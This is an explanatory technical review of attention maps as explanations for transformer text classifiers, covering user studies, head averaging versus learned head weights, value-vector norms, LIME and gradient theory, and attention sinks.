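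Scores can also be drawn as bars instead of colours. A bar has a visible zero and maximum, and its area does not grow with word length. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with bars, the effect of word length disappeared, but most of the other distortions remained. They also adjusted the colours to cancel the predicted misreadings. This removed a drift in the ratings over the course of the experiment but introduced a new distortion by word length.

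### The CLS-A experiment

Bhan and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether averaged attention helps readers. They applied CLS-A, their average of last-layer attention, to three versions of DistilBERT, a smaller BERT with six layers. One version labelled film reviews as positive or negative, one distinguished horror films from comedies, and one distinguished action films from dramas.

The 100 participants all worked for the same data science consulting firm. Each did one of the three tasks, labelling 100 texts by pressing one of two keys. The words in each text had blue backgrounds whose strength was set by CLS-A, LIME, SHAP or a random generator, chosen at random for each text. Bhan and colleagues measured how long the participants took and how often they chose the correct label. The participants in the genre tasks knew that the colours might help and were asked to balance speed with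 accuracy. Those who labelled reviews received no such instructions.

| | CLS-A | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, time (seconds) | 10.52 | 10.83 | 10.74 | 11.21 |
| Task 2, time (seconds) | 9.13 | 8.72 | 8.74 | 8.79 |
| Task 3, time (seconds) | 10.85 | 11.25 | 11.66 | 12.28 |
| Task 1, correct (%) | 96.1 | 96.4 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Task 2, correct (%) | 80.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 79.9 |
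| Task 3, correct (%) | 85.9 | 84.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 |

People were significantly faster with averaged attention than with random shading in task 1, the film reviews (by 0.69 seconds), and in task 3 (by 1.43 seconds). In task 2, they were 0.34 seconds slower. The significance test was one-sided, so it could detect only whether a method was faster than random shading, not whether this slowdown was more than chance. A regression that also accounted for text length and the classifier's confidence again found a significant gain in tasks 1 and 3 but no significant gain in task 2.

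Accuracy was between 0.9 and 2.9 percentage points higher with averaged attention than with random shading. The significance tests covered only the times, so the evidence for these small gains is weaker. Bhan and colleagues conclude that averaged attention helps people about as much as LIME and SHAP do and requires much less computation.

Bhan and colleagues set all negative LIME and SHAP scores to zero so that the maps would be comparable with attention maps. This removed the two methods' main advantage, which is that they can show which words count against the predicted class. The experiment therefore found a tie between attention and weakened versions of LIME and SHAP, which limits the conclusion.

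The experiment also included only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so following a map toward the classifier's label could only help people. In ordinary use, the classifier's label would sometimes be wrong, and the experiment could not measure how often people would follow the map to that error.

No one labelled unshaded texts either. Random colours may distract readers, so a method could beat random colours and still be no better than plain text.

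The paper also contradicts itself in several places. Its description of the method gives 50, 25 and 25 participants for the three tasks, but its results section gives 100, 50 and 50. Task 2 is described as horror against comedy in one place and action against drama in another, so it is unclear which genres produced the slower times. For task 3, one sentence lists SHAP as the other method with significantly faster times than random shading, and the next lists LIME.

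### Why faster labelling does not show faithfulness

Heat maps could help readers without reflecting how the classifier reached its answers, as with the system that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. A program that ignored the classifier and coloured every word that appears in a dictionary of positive and negative terms would probably still help people label film reviews faster.

A faithful map can also slow readers down. For the beer-review classifier of Zhou and colleagues, it would colour only "a" and "the", which would hinder anyone trying to find out whether the reviewer liked the beer. Labelling speed therefore measures whether the coloured words are the words people need for the task, which depends on plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats this practical benefit as a separate quality called utility, which is how well an explanation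 helps people achieve a goal.

Some independent evidence suggests that attention picks out words that people look at. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) compared a sentiment classifier's attention weights with recordings of readers' eye movements. For a window of four words, the weights and the eye movements shared about 50% of the words in one collection of recordings and about 40% in another. Random weights shared fewer. This overlap would help explain why the shading speeds up labelling, but it does not show that the classifier and the readers used these words in the same way.

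### When the task is hard for people

People can label most film reviews correctly without help. Fake hotel reviews are much harder to recognise, and averaged attention performed worse on that task. Lai and colleagues used 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 that paid writers had invented. BERT told them apart with 90.9% accuracy, and a simple linear classifier reached 86.3%. In one experiment, 480 people judged 20 reviews each, with the ten most important words highlighted. The highlights came from BERT's attention (computed as in CLS-A), LIME applied to BERT, or the linear classifier. Half of the participants first worked through examples with explanations.

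People were more accurate with LIME than with attention, and most accurate with the linear classifier. All the differences were significant, whether or not people had seen the examples first. This seems to contradict the tie that Bhan and colleagues found between attention and LIME. The results probably differ because LIME's scores kept their positive and negative signs in this study and appeared in red and green, while attention appeared in blue.

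Another experiment by Lai and colleagues supports this explanation. After a tutorial, some people saw words from a linear classifier highlighted in red and green, and others saw the same words highlighted only in blue. People were right about 60% of the time without highlights, and blue highlights did not significantly improve on that. Red and green highlights raised accuracy to about 70%. The scores were the same too, so the gain came from showing their signs.

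Signed colours do not necessarily help people understand the classifier better. When a review has more red words than green, the colours almost reveal the prediction, so people can follow it without understanding why any word matters. In interviews with 16 students, all 12 who had studied highlighted examples were confused about why the words indicated a genuine or a fake review. For example, "Chicago" was a strong sign of a fake because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of particular places. These highlights were faithful, since a linear classifier's coefficients directly determine its output, but the students did not find them plausible.

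Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, instead studied five medical specialists, who each sorted 200 research articles by type of study, such as systematic review or randomised trial. The classifier was XLNet, a transformer similar to BERT, and each word's score was its attention in the last layer, averaged over the heads. The specialists saw the article summaries either as plain text or with the scores shown by coloured backgrounds, darker letters for important words, or a bar under each word. After each article they rated the highlights and the classifier's predicted probability from 1 to 5.

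Readers found the highlights of little help. For systematic reviews, coloured backgrounds received an average rating of 2.58 and bars 1.75. For the other types of article, coloured backgrounds and darker letters scored between about 2 and 2.4, and bars about 1.6. The predicted probability scored above 4 for every type of article, regardless of how the words were highlighted.

Bars got low ratings even though they were the more accurate display, having removed the effect of word length in the study by Schuff and colleagues. The specialists also found bars the most frustrating, with an average frustration score of 49.4, compared with 30.3 for coloured backgrounds and 27.8 for plain text. Mental demand seemed lower with coloured backgrounds (37.2) than with plain text (46.1), but with five participants and widely varying scores, this difference could easily be chance. The study of specialists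 also measured only their opinions, not whether the highlights led to better classification.

### Misplaced trust

A heat map can make people trust a classifier's prediction even when the map contains no information. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, showed this with the same kind of hotel reviews and a linear classifier that was right 87% of the time. Participants saw the classifier's prediction and then made their own. When the review also had a heat map of the most heavily weighted words, they followed the classifier in 78.7% of cases. When the map coloured random words instead, they followed it in 73.4% of cases, still significantly more often than with no map.

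The real maps raised the participants' accuracy from 61.9% to 72.5%. Because the classifier was usually right, anything that made people follow it more often would have raised their accuracy. Following correct predictions more often than incorrect ones would be a better sign of understanding, but with the real maps this difference was not statistically significant. The maps did not come from attention, but the random condition suggests that coloured words can persuade people however the colours are chosen.

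*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) tested whether attention maps help people predict if a model will correctly answer a question about an image. People were right 57.18% of the time without the maps and 56.87% of the time with them. The maps didn't help because people expected a correct answer whenever the attention fell on a relevant part of the image, but the model often answered incorrectly even then. A text classifier's map can mislead readers in the same way if the model attends to "superb" but still misclassifies the review.

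Showing how reliable each highlight is might reduce misplaced trust. *HoT* (2025) has language models mark the facts that support their answers, but notes that these marks may lead people to accept wrong answers. It therefore had a second model rate each mark as high, medium or low confidence. The second model gave a low rating to 13.8% of the marks in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in correct answers. The paper suggests using the opacity of the colour to show the rating.

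The ratings only weakly separate right answers from wrong ones, since 73.0% of the marks in wrong answers still received a high rating. The suggestion is also hard to apply to attention maps, where colour strength already shows the score. Printing the classifier's predicted probability beside the text is easier, and the specialists in the study by Carvallo and colleagues found that information most useful.

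## What does averaging lose when heads do different things?

The heads of a transformer often attend to different things. If only one of twelve heads gives a decisive word a high weight, averaging it with the other eleven lowers the word's score. Averaging makes sense if the heads are all rough measurements of the same quantity, because their errors then partly cancel.

### The arithmetic of dilution

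Suppose one head in a layer of twelve gives "superb" a weight of .90 and the other eleven give it .02 each. Every head gives "film" a weight of .10.

| | Head 1 | Each of heads 2–12 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | .90 | .02 | .093 | .90 |
| film | .10 | .10 | .100 | .10 |

The mean weight for "superb" across the 12 heads is (.90 + 11 × .02) / 12 = .093, so averaging ranks it below "film". Taking the maximum across heads instead ranks "superb" far above "film".

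The correct order depends on how much the classifier uses head 1. Let *w* be that head's share of the influence, and let the other eleven heads divide the rest equally. The score of "superb" is then .90*w* + .02(1 − *w*), and the score of "film" is always .10, so "superb" scores higher whenever *w* is above 1/11, or .091. The plain mean sets *w* to 1/12, or .083, so it puts the words in the wrong order once head 1's actual share is slightly larger than that. But if the classifier doesn't use head 1 at all, "superb" should score only .02, and the maximum of .90 is far too high.

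The classifier itself never averages attention weights. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, write the output of an attention layer as a sum over heads, which for the [CLS] position is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j^{(h)} \, W_O^{(h)} v_j^{(h)}$$

Here $W_O^{(h)}$ is the part of the layer's output matrix that applies to head *h*. The product $W_O^{(h)} v_j^{(h)}$ differs between heads, and a head that produces small vectors has little effect even if its weights are high. If the product were the same in every head, the output would depend only on each token's total attention, and averaging would lose nothing.

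The mean and the maximum over heads can also both fail on the same text. Lopardo and colleagues show a review where both rank "popular" as the most important word to a sentiment classifier. Neither LIME nor any of the gradient methods they tried ranked it first.

### What single heads attend to

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran the smaller BERT model, without fine-tuning, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Four heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one.

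Clark and colleagues also tested whether heads link grammatically related words. For each word in a set of annotated newspaper sentences, they took the other word with the highest weight as the head's prediction of a grammatical partner. They compared these predictions with a baseline that always picks the word a fixed distance away.

| Relation | Best head | Correct (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
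| Article and its noun | layer 8, head 11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and its verb | layer 8, head 10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive and its noun | layer 7, head 6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | layer 9, head 6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| All relations together | layer 7, head 6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Several heads are very accurate on one grammatical relation, but none does well on all of them. A model that combined all the heads, with a learned weight for each, found 61% of the grammatical links, and 77% when the weights could also depend on the two words involved. Although the task wasn't classification, the result suggests that the most useful weight for a head can change from word to word.

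In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied BERT after fine-tuning on seven tasks, including film-review sentiment. They sorted the attention grids into five patterns: vertical stripes on special tokens, diagonals along neighbouring tokens, a mixture of the two, blocks that separate two input sentences, and irregular grids that vary with the text. They labelled about 400 grids by hand and trained an image classifier on them to sort the rest. The irregular grids, which they considered most likely to capture meaningful relations, made up 32% to 61% of the total, depending on the task. An average over all heads and layers also includes the remaining grids, which reflect the layout of the input more than its content.

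*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) offers a reason for such specialisation. It argues that relations that share a head interfere with each other, and that spreading them over several heads reduces the interference. Averaging the attention weights mixes these relations together again.

### Heads that a model can do without

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) measured how many heads a translation model needs. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. Closing 38 of the 48 heads that process the English sentence lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15 points. For film subtitles, closing 44 of the 48 lowered it by 0.25 points. The last heads to close were those that attended to neighbouring words or followed grammatical relations.

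Michel and colleagues found similar redundancy in BERT classifiers. Without any retraining, they could remove up to 40% of the heads from a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and up to 60% (about 86 of 144) from a film-review classifier, with no noticeable loss. An average over all 144 heads would give 60% of its weight to heads that the film-review classifier can do without.

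These heads may still have contributed. A head may be dispensable only because another one supplies the same information, and removing both could do harm. Performance fell sharply once Michel and colleagues removed more heads.

Kovaleva and colleagues tested something closer to what a heat map displays. They gave every token in a head the same weight instead of removing the head, which erased its attention pattern but still let it pass on information. Disabling certain heads this way improved performance in every task, by up to 1.2 percentage points for a single head. Disabling the entire first layer raised the score on one task by 3.2 points.

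They also found two heads that linked words with related roles in an event, such as "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". These links look meaningful to a reader, but disabling either head did not lower accuracy on any of the tasks. A head's attention map can therefore look plausible even when the head contributes little to the classifier's performance.

### Head roles since 2025

The studies from 2019 suggested that a small, stable set of heads accounts for most of a model's performance. More recent research suggests that a head's importance depends on the other heads. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) learned a gate between 0 and 1 for every head in four Llama 3 language models, once with a slight pressure to open the gates and once with a slight pressure to close them. They called a head facilitating if its gate stayed open both times, interfering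 if it stayed closed both times, and irrelevant if it opened or closed with the pressure.

On grammar and common sense tasks, about 64% of heads were irrelevant and about a quarter were facilitating. On mathematics tasks, 53% were facilitating. But heads' roles changed when Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure from ten random starting points. Across all tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run. In most of the models, fewer than 5% of heads were facilitating in every run on grammar and common sense tasks. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several different sets of heads, each sufficient for the task.

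*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) builds on this result, using the three roles to correct overconfident errors by intervening on heads. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026), a pruning method, accounts for the same dependence by recalculating the importance of all remaining heads after each removal, because the old scores no longer apply.

Heads that a model doesn't need also add noise to an attention map. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) shows this in a simplified mathematical model in which only one token matters. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head that does not attend to the relevant token has to attend to irrelevant ones. A modified softmax whose weights can sum to less than 1 reduces this noise.

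Clark and colleagues suspect that heads in BERT attend to the separator token, [SEP], as a way of doing nothing when their function does not apply. For example, in the head that links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP].

If they are right, renormalising each head's attention over the words before averaging is risky. When an idle head puts .95 of its attention on [SEP], renormalising would make the remaining .05 on the words count as much as the full attention of a head that is in use.

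### When the maximum helps

Taking the maximum across heads relies on the assumption that the head with the highest weight on a word is the one that matters. Voita and colleagues found some support for this. They measured each head's confidence, the average of its highest attention weight over many tokens, and estimated its importance by tracing the model's output back through the network. Confident heads were generally important. One clear exception was the most important head in the first layer, which tended to attend most to the rarest words in a sentence. Its confidence was low, so taking the maximum could hide its effect.

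In general, high weights don't reliably indicate importance. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) points out that a head that focuses on a few tokens can be as important as one that spreads its attention widely. The maximum is also sensitive to idle heads. If one of them puts .90 on a comma, the comma's maximum is at least .90, whatever the other eleven weights are. That head adds only .075 to the comma's mean.

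Choosing a single head instead of averaging doesn't easily solve the problem. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports that early experiments on BERT-like models gave little hope of finding one head or layer whose weights look plausible to people. This result doesn't show whether the weights are faithful to how the model makes its predictions.

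### Giving each head its own weight

A more principled approach replaces the equal shares of the mean with a weight for each head:

$$s_t = \sum_{h=1}^{K} w_h \, \alpha_t^{(h)}$$

The plain mean sets every $w_h$ to 1/*K*. The difficulty is finding better values. One candidate is the importance score that Michel and colleagues used to decide which heads to remove:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \mathrm{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)} \right|$$

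Here $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the output of head *h* for text *x*, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which measures the classifier's error. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the head's output were scaled slightly up or down. The absolute value prevents texts where the head lowers the loss from cancelling texts where it raises the loss. Because the score is averaged over many texts, a head gets the same weight for every text, even one where it has little or no effect.

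*GMAR* (2025) instead calculates new weights for every input. It was built for image classifiers, which divide a picture into patches and treat them much like tokens. The method has four steps:

1. Run the classifier and take the logit of the predicted class.
2. Compute the gradient of this logit at the attention layers and split it by head.
3. Add up the absolute values for each head, or take the square root of the sum of squares, and divide by the total over all heads.
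4. Multiply each head's attention weights by the result before combining the layers.

On a collection of small images, this did better than equal weights on all four measures of faithfulness. For instance, showing the classifier only the highlighted parts of an image raised its confidence in about 56% of cases, compared with 46% for equal weights. Grad-CAM, an older gradient-based method, reached 66% and also did better on one other measure.

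*GMAR* uses only the size of the gradient to weight heads, so a head that counts strongly against the predicted class gets a high weight. The published algorithm also appears to compute one weight per head number and apply it in every layer, although heads with the same number in different layers do not correspond. *GMAR* includes no test on text.

The closest evidence for text comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry's *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025). Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient for each head in each layer of a language model. They removed random halves of the input, recorded how the probability of the model's answer changed, and chose the coefficients that best predicted these changes. AT2 uses the same coefficients to explain new answers, without removing any more input.

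AT2 consistently predicted the effect of removing parts of the input better than the plain mean did. It performed about as well as a separate model fitted to many removals for each answer. One example shows why the heads need different weights. A model had to find the shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. One head attended to the three field-goal distances, while two others attended to unrelated parts of the report. The mean over all heads gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

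The coefficients worked nearly as well when Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned them from general examples instead of the task itself. This stability seems to conflict with Nam and colleagues' finding that heads change roles. The results may differ because Nam and colleagues switched heads off, which changes what the remaining heads must contribute, while AT2 leaves every head on. Ordinary predictions also use every head, so the changing roles may be less of a problem for explaining them with head weights than it seems.

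Learning the coefficients took 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or 64,000 runs of the model. For a classifier that needs 10 to 70 milliseconds per text, those runs would take 11 to 75 minutes, one text at a time. That is practical for a classifier in regular use. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested only models that generate text, so we don't know how much a BERT classifier would gain. *Learning to Explain* works with BERT and keeps the heads separate, but it learns to match human rationales.

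### The case for the plain mean

*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of models that combine text with other kinds of data, describes averaging as widely used but calls combining heads and layers a major issue for explanations based on attention.

The mean is easy to compute and reproduce, and it has no parameters that a developer could adjust until the map looks convincing. It is also less sensitive than the maximum to a change in one head. If the weight of "superb" in head 1 fell from .90 to .60, its maximum would fall by .30 but its mean by only .025. Learned weights can be more faithful, but they need training data and must be retrained whenever the classifier changes.

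The loss from averaging may also be small within one layer, because Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer often have similar attention patterns. In the last layer, attention from [CLS] was about as broad as if it were spread evenly over 49 tokens, so there are few high weights for averaging to dilute. However, they measured this before fine-tuning, and Kovaleva and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually changes the last two layers most. A developer should therefore check how similar the heads' attention patterns are in the finished classifier.

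A simple way to do this is to show the spread across heads beside the mean:

| | Mean | Lowest | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | .093 | .02 | .90 | .24 |
| film | .100 | .10 | .10 | 0 |

The means are almost equal, but the other columns show that the heads' weights differ widely for "superb" and are similar for "film". On a heat map, the mean could set the colour and a small mark could flag words with a wide spread. AttViz already plots the mean, maximum and minimum for each token. T³-Vis, by Li and colleagues, shows a grid of every head's importance for a whole dataset or for one text. Users can also switch off a head and see how the result for that text changes.

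The spread shows where the choice between mean and maximum matters, but not which head the classifier used. Leave-one-out can help with this, and it takes less compute when a developer applies it only to the flagged words.

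## Why can a word with high attention contribute little to the verdict?

An attention map would be incomplete even if every head were weighted correctly, because an attention weight only sets how much of a token's value vector enters a head's output. The vector itself may be close to zero, count against the predicted class, or favour all classes equally. In each case, the word can be strongly coloured on the map without having helped to produce the verdict.

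### The one-layer classifier

Lopardo and colleagues make this gap precise by studying a classifier with a single attention layer. They leave out residual connections and feed-forward blocks, so little computation follows the softmax. Each head sums the value vectors, weighted by the attention of [CLS], and a linear layer turns the sum into one number. The output *f* is the mean of these numbers over the heads, and the classifier labels a review positive if *f* is above zero.

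A linear layer gives the same result whether it acts on the whole sum or on each value vector before the addition. The output is therefore

$$f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{h=1}^{K}\sum_{t} \alpha_t^{(h)} u_t^{(h)}, \qquad u_t^{(h)} = w^{(h)} \cdot v_t^{(h)}$$

where $w^{(h)}$ is the part of the final layer that applies to head *h*. The number $u_t^{(h)}$ is what the head's output would be if token *t* had all of its attention. As in the attention probes described earlier, the contribution of a token is its part of *f*.

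If all value vectors had the same effect on the output, with every *u* equal to 1, each word's contribution would equal its averaged attention score. But such a classifier would be useless, because the weights in each head sum to 1 and its output would therefore be 1 for every text.

In the example "charming but dull", suppose *u* is +1 for "charming" in both heads, −1 for "dull" in head 1, −6 for "dull" in head 2, and 0 for the other three tokens.

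| | charming | dull |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, head 1 | .60 | .10 |
| *u*, head 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Attention weight, head 2 | .10 | .30 |
| *u*, head 2 | +1 | −6 |
| Averaged attention score | .35 | .20 |
| Contribution | +.35 | −.95 |

The output is .35 − .95 = −.60, so the verdict is negative. "Charming" is the most strongly coloured word on the map, but it is the only word that made a positive contribution.

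Leave-one-out results are consistent with the contributions. If we remove "dull" and rescale the remaining weights in each head to sum to 1, the output rises from −.60 to +.405 and the verdict changes to positive. Removing "charming" lowers the output to −1.125, making the verdict more negative.

Averaging over heads can cause a further error, even for a developer who knows the average *u* of every word. The averaged attention of "dull" is .20 and its average *u* is −3.5, which multiply to −.70. The correct contribution is −.95, and the product misses it because the head with the more extreme *u* also gives "dull" more attention. For "charming", whose *u* is the same in both heads, multiplying the averages gives the correct +.35.

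### Sign and class

Only *u* can determine the sign of a contribution. Lopardo and colleagues compare several methods on the review where averaged attention ranked "popular" first. All of them mark "questionable" as highly important, but only LIME and gradient times input mark it as counting against a positive verdict.

With more than two classes, each token has a separate *u* for every class but still only one attention weight per head. Suppose a classifier sorts news into politics, business and sport, and the token "uk" has a weight of .30 in every head. If its *u* is +2 for politics, +1 for business and −1 for sport, it contributes +.60, +.30 and −.30 to the three logits. The attention map is the same whichever class we want to explain.

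A token can even have a high weight and a large *u* without affecting the verdict. If *u* were +2 for all three classes, "uk" would add .60 to every logit. The final softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities would not change.

### Why one number per word is not enough

The removal results differ somewhat from the contributions because a removed word's attention weight shifts to the remaining tokens. Removing "dull" changes the output by 1.005, although its contribution is −.95, and removing "charming" changes it by .525 instead of .35. Without "charming", the weight of "dull" in head 1 rises from .10 to .25.

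Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that this obstacle is general. An additive model gives every token a fixed score and sums the scores, so each further "perfect" in a text would raise the output by the same amount. In a transformer, the attention weights sum to 1 however many tokens there are. If a text only repeats "perfect", the value vectors are identical, so adding more copies changes neither their weighted average nor the output.

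The proof ignores position embeddings, which could in principle reveal the length of the text. Leemann and colleagues therefore also trained ordinary BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on artificial texts in which the correct output was a sum of word scores. On texts that repeated "perfect", these models produced almost constant outputs, while simple networks without attention learned well that the output should rise with each repetition.

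SLALOM, the alternative from Leemann and colleagues, gives each token two numbers, a signed value and an importance. Its output is the average of the values weighted by a softmax of the importances, which is the formula of the one-layer classifier with a single head. Leemann and colleagues fit these numbers to the classifier's outputs on many short or altered texts instead of reading them from the attention weights, so the method also works on models whose internals are inaccessible.

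In one film review, SLALOM gave "the" a positive value but a very low importance. The word on its own would favour a positive verdict, but it hardly mattered beside other words. SLALOM also predicted the effect of removing up to ten random tokens with as much as 70% less error than the closest competing method.

A word's value and its importance measure different things. Leemann and colleagues compared both with the word scores of a simple classifier based on word counts. The average rank correlation was .643 for the values and .338 for the importances. The lower correlation is unsurprising, since importances are not meant to show which class a word supports. But the importances did about as well as the values at finding the words that human annotators had marked as relevant (.724 against .716, where .5 is chance). An unsigned score can therefore look plausible to readers without showing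 the direction of a word's effect.

### Gradients in the one-layer classifier

The one-layer classifier also shows how attention relates to two of its rivals, the gradient and LIME. Theorem 4.1 of Lopardo and colleagues gives the gradient of the output with respect to the embedding $e_t$ of token *t*. With $f_h$ for the output of head *h*, it is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{h=1}^{K} \alpha_t^{(h)} \left[ (W_v^{(h)})^\top w^{(h)} + \frac{u_t^{(h)} - f_h}{\sqrt{d_k}} \, (W_k^{(h)})^\top q^{(h)} \right]$$

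where $W_v^{(h)}$ and $W_k^{(h)}$ are the matrices that produce the values and keys, and $q^{(h)}$ is the query of [CLS].

Changing a token's embedding changes its value vector, which gives the first term. It also changes the token's key, which shifts attention toward or away from the token and gives the second term. More attention on a token raises the head's output only if the token's $u_t$ is above the current output $f_h$, which is why the second term contains the difference $u_t - f_h$. For a token whose value vector is typical of the text, this difference is close to zero, and so is the second term.

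Both terms contain the attention weight as a factor, so the gradient is roughly proportional to attention. Lopardo and colleagues expect averaged attention to correlate with the mean of the gradient's entries and with the sum of their absolute values. They do not expect the maximum over heads to correlate with either, and they warn that the relation may not hold in deeper models.

This built-in correlation is weak evidence that either method is right. Within a head, the gradient's first term differs between tokens only through the attention weight, and it does not depend on *u*. A separator with a *u* of 0 therefore has the same first term as a word with a large *u* and the same weight. Both the attention weight and the gradient's size can be large for a token that contributes nothing.

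The gradient can differ from the attention weight for several reasons. The entries of $(W_v)^\top w$ may be negative, so a positive weight can produce a negative gradient score. A token with an unusual value vector has a large second term in its gradient, which may strengthen or cancel the first. The gradients of different heads can also point in opposite directions and cancel, whereas attention weights cannot cancel because they are never negative.

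Lopardo and colleagues leave out constant terms, so $W_v e_t$ is the value vector. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding therefore turns the first term into $\alpha_t u_t$, averaged over the heads, which is exactly the token's contribution. Gradient times input also includes the second term, which is an effect of shifting attention. In this classifier, multiplying each attention weight by the output's gradient with respect to that weight gives the contribution alone.

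### LIME in the one-layer classifier

LIME masks words by replacing them with a placeholder for unknown words, [UNK]. Theorem 5.1 of Lopardo and colleagues concerns the score that LIME approaches when it uses many altered texts. Its leading term for word *j* is

$$\beta_j \approx \frac{3}{2K}\sum_{h=1}^{K}\sum_{t:\,\text{token } t = j} \left( \alpha_t^{(h)} u_t^{(h)} - \tilde{\alpha}_t^{(h)} \tilde{u}_t^{(h)} \right)$$

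where the symbols with a tilde are the attention weight and *u* of the placeholder at the same position. LIME therefore measures 1.5 times the difference between the word's contribution and the placeholder's. The factor of 1.5 is the same for all words and does not affect their order.

For a single token, this score is linear in its attention weight. The slope depends on *u*, so it differs between tokens and can be negative. This is why LIME can be linear in attention and still rank the words differently than attention does. When *u* is zero, the attention weight has no effect on the word's contribution, and Lopardo and colleagues count this as an advantage of LIME over attention.

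Because of the second part of the formula, LIME gives a word a score near zero when the placeholder contributes as much as the word it replaces, even if the word's contribution is large. The score therefore depends on the choice of placeholder.

The theorem applies to long texts in which every word is different and which fill only a small part of the classifier's window. Under these conditions, replacing a few words hardly changes the softmax denominator, and the error shrinks faster than the scores as the window grows. "Charming but dull", with five tokens, is far too short for the theorem to apply. The theorem also assumes that each token's share of the attention becomes small in a long window, which excludes heads that put most of their attention on one token.

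The formula still worked well on a real review with repeated words (99 tokens, 71 distinct words). Five runs of LIME with default settings gave scores close to the predicted ones.

Lopardo and colleagues also trained a classifier with six layers of six heads, which labelled 82.22% of film reviews correctly. They could not derive a formula for this classifier, so they compared LIME's scores for one review with the average attention over the heads of the first layer. The correlation was −.424. They attribute the minus sign to the review being negative, because LIME gives negative scores to words that support a negative verdict. When they used the absolute values of LIME's scores, the correlation was .672.

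A correlation of .672 means that attention accounts for about 45% of the variation in the size of LIME's scores. Attention reflected part of the size of the effects but not their direction, as we would expect from the one-layer formula. However, a single review is little evidence, and this result used the first layer, while most attention maps use the last.

### The length of what a token passes on

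In BERT, each token adds a vector to an attention layer's output instead of a single number. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of this vector, which mathematicians call its norm. For all heads of a layer together, the score of token *j* is

$$\left\lVert \sum_{h=1}^{K} \alpha_j^{(h)} \, W_O^{(h)} v_j^{(h)} \right\rVert$$

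Here $W_O^{(h)}$ is again head *h*'s part of the output matrix. Adding the heads' vectors before measuring the length lets vectors that point in opposite directions cancel.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to the smaller BERT, before fine-tuning, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. They first measured how much the vectors vary in length before the attention weights scale them. Averaged over the heads, the standard deviation was 22% of the mean, so the correction is modest for many tokens. But in the head with the greatest relative variation, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest (12.66 against 0.96).

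The correction is largest for special tokens and punctuation, which had very high weights but generally contributed little. The table shows the rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its vector before weighting.

| Token type | Correlation |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −.69 |
| [CLS] | −.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −.25 |
| All other tokens | −.06 |

High weights clearly tend to go with short vectors for [SEP], so the two factors cancel. Among ordinary words, weight and vector length are almost unrelated.

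Common words also have shorter vectors. When Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from the most to the least frequent in BERT's training data, rank had a correlation of .75 with vector length but only .06 with attention weight. BERT reduces the influence of words such as "the" mainly through their shorter vectors, and a map of attention weights doesn't show vector length.

Translation models can be checked against known answers, because people can say which source word a translated word corresponds to. In a German–English model, choosing the source word with the highest attention weight gave an alignment error of 29.8% in the best layer. Choosing the word with the longest weighted vector reduced the error to 25.0%, which was better than one standard alignment program (28.4%) but worse than another (21.0%).

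Unlike an attention weight, a norm reflects the size of what a token adds, but it doesn't show the sign or the class. In the one-layer example, where each token adds one number, the norm is that number's absolute value. It would correctly rank "dull" (.95) above "charming" (.35), but it would give both words positive scores.

When the vectors have more entries, even the ranking of the tokens can be wrong. Suppose two tokens add the vectors (3, 4) and (0, 5), both of length 5. If the classifier's next step uses only the first entry, the first token contributes 3 and the second contributes nothing.

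### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a disproportionate share of the attention although it carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of the phenomenon. In BERT and RoBERTa, the sinks are mainly [CLS], [SEP] and their equivalents. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often receives the highest weight in 98% of the heads.

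The token that acts as the sink changes with depth. According to *What are you sinking?* (2025), attention in BERT concentrates on [CLS] in the early layers and on [SEP] in the middle layers. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP]. Their passages were mostly 128 tokens long with two separators, which would together receive about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly. Some heads in the deepest layers focused on full stops and commas instead.

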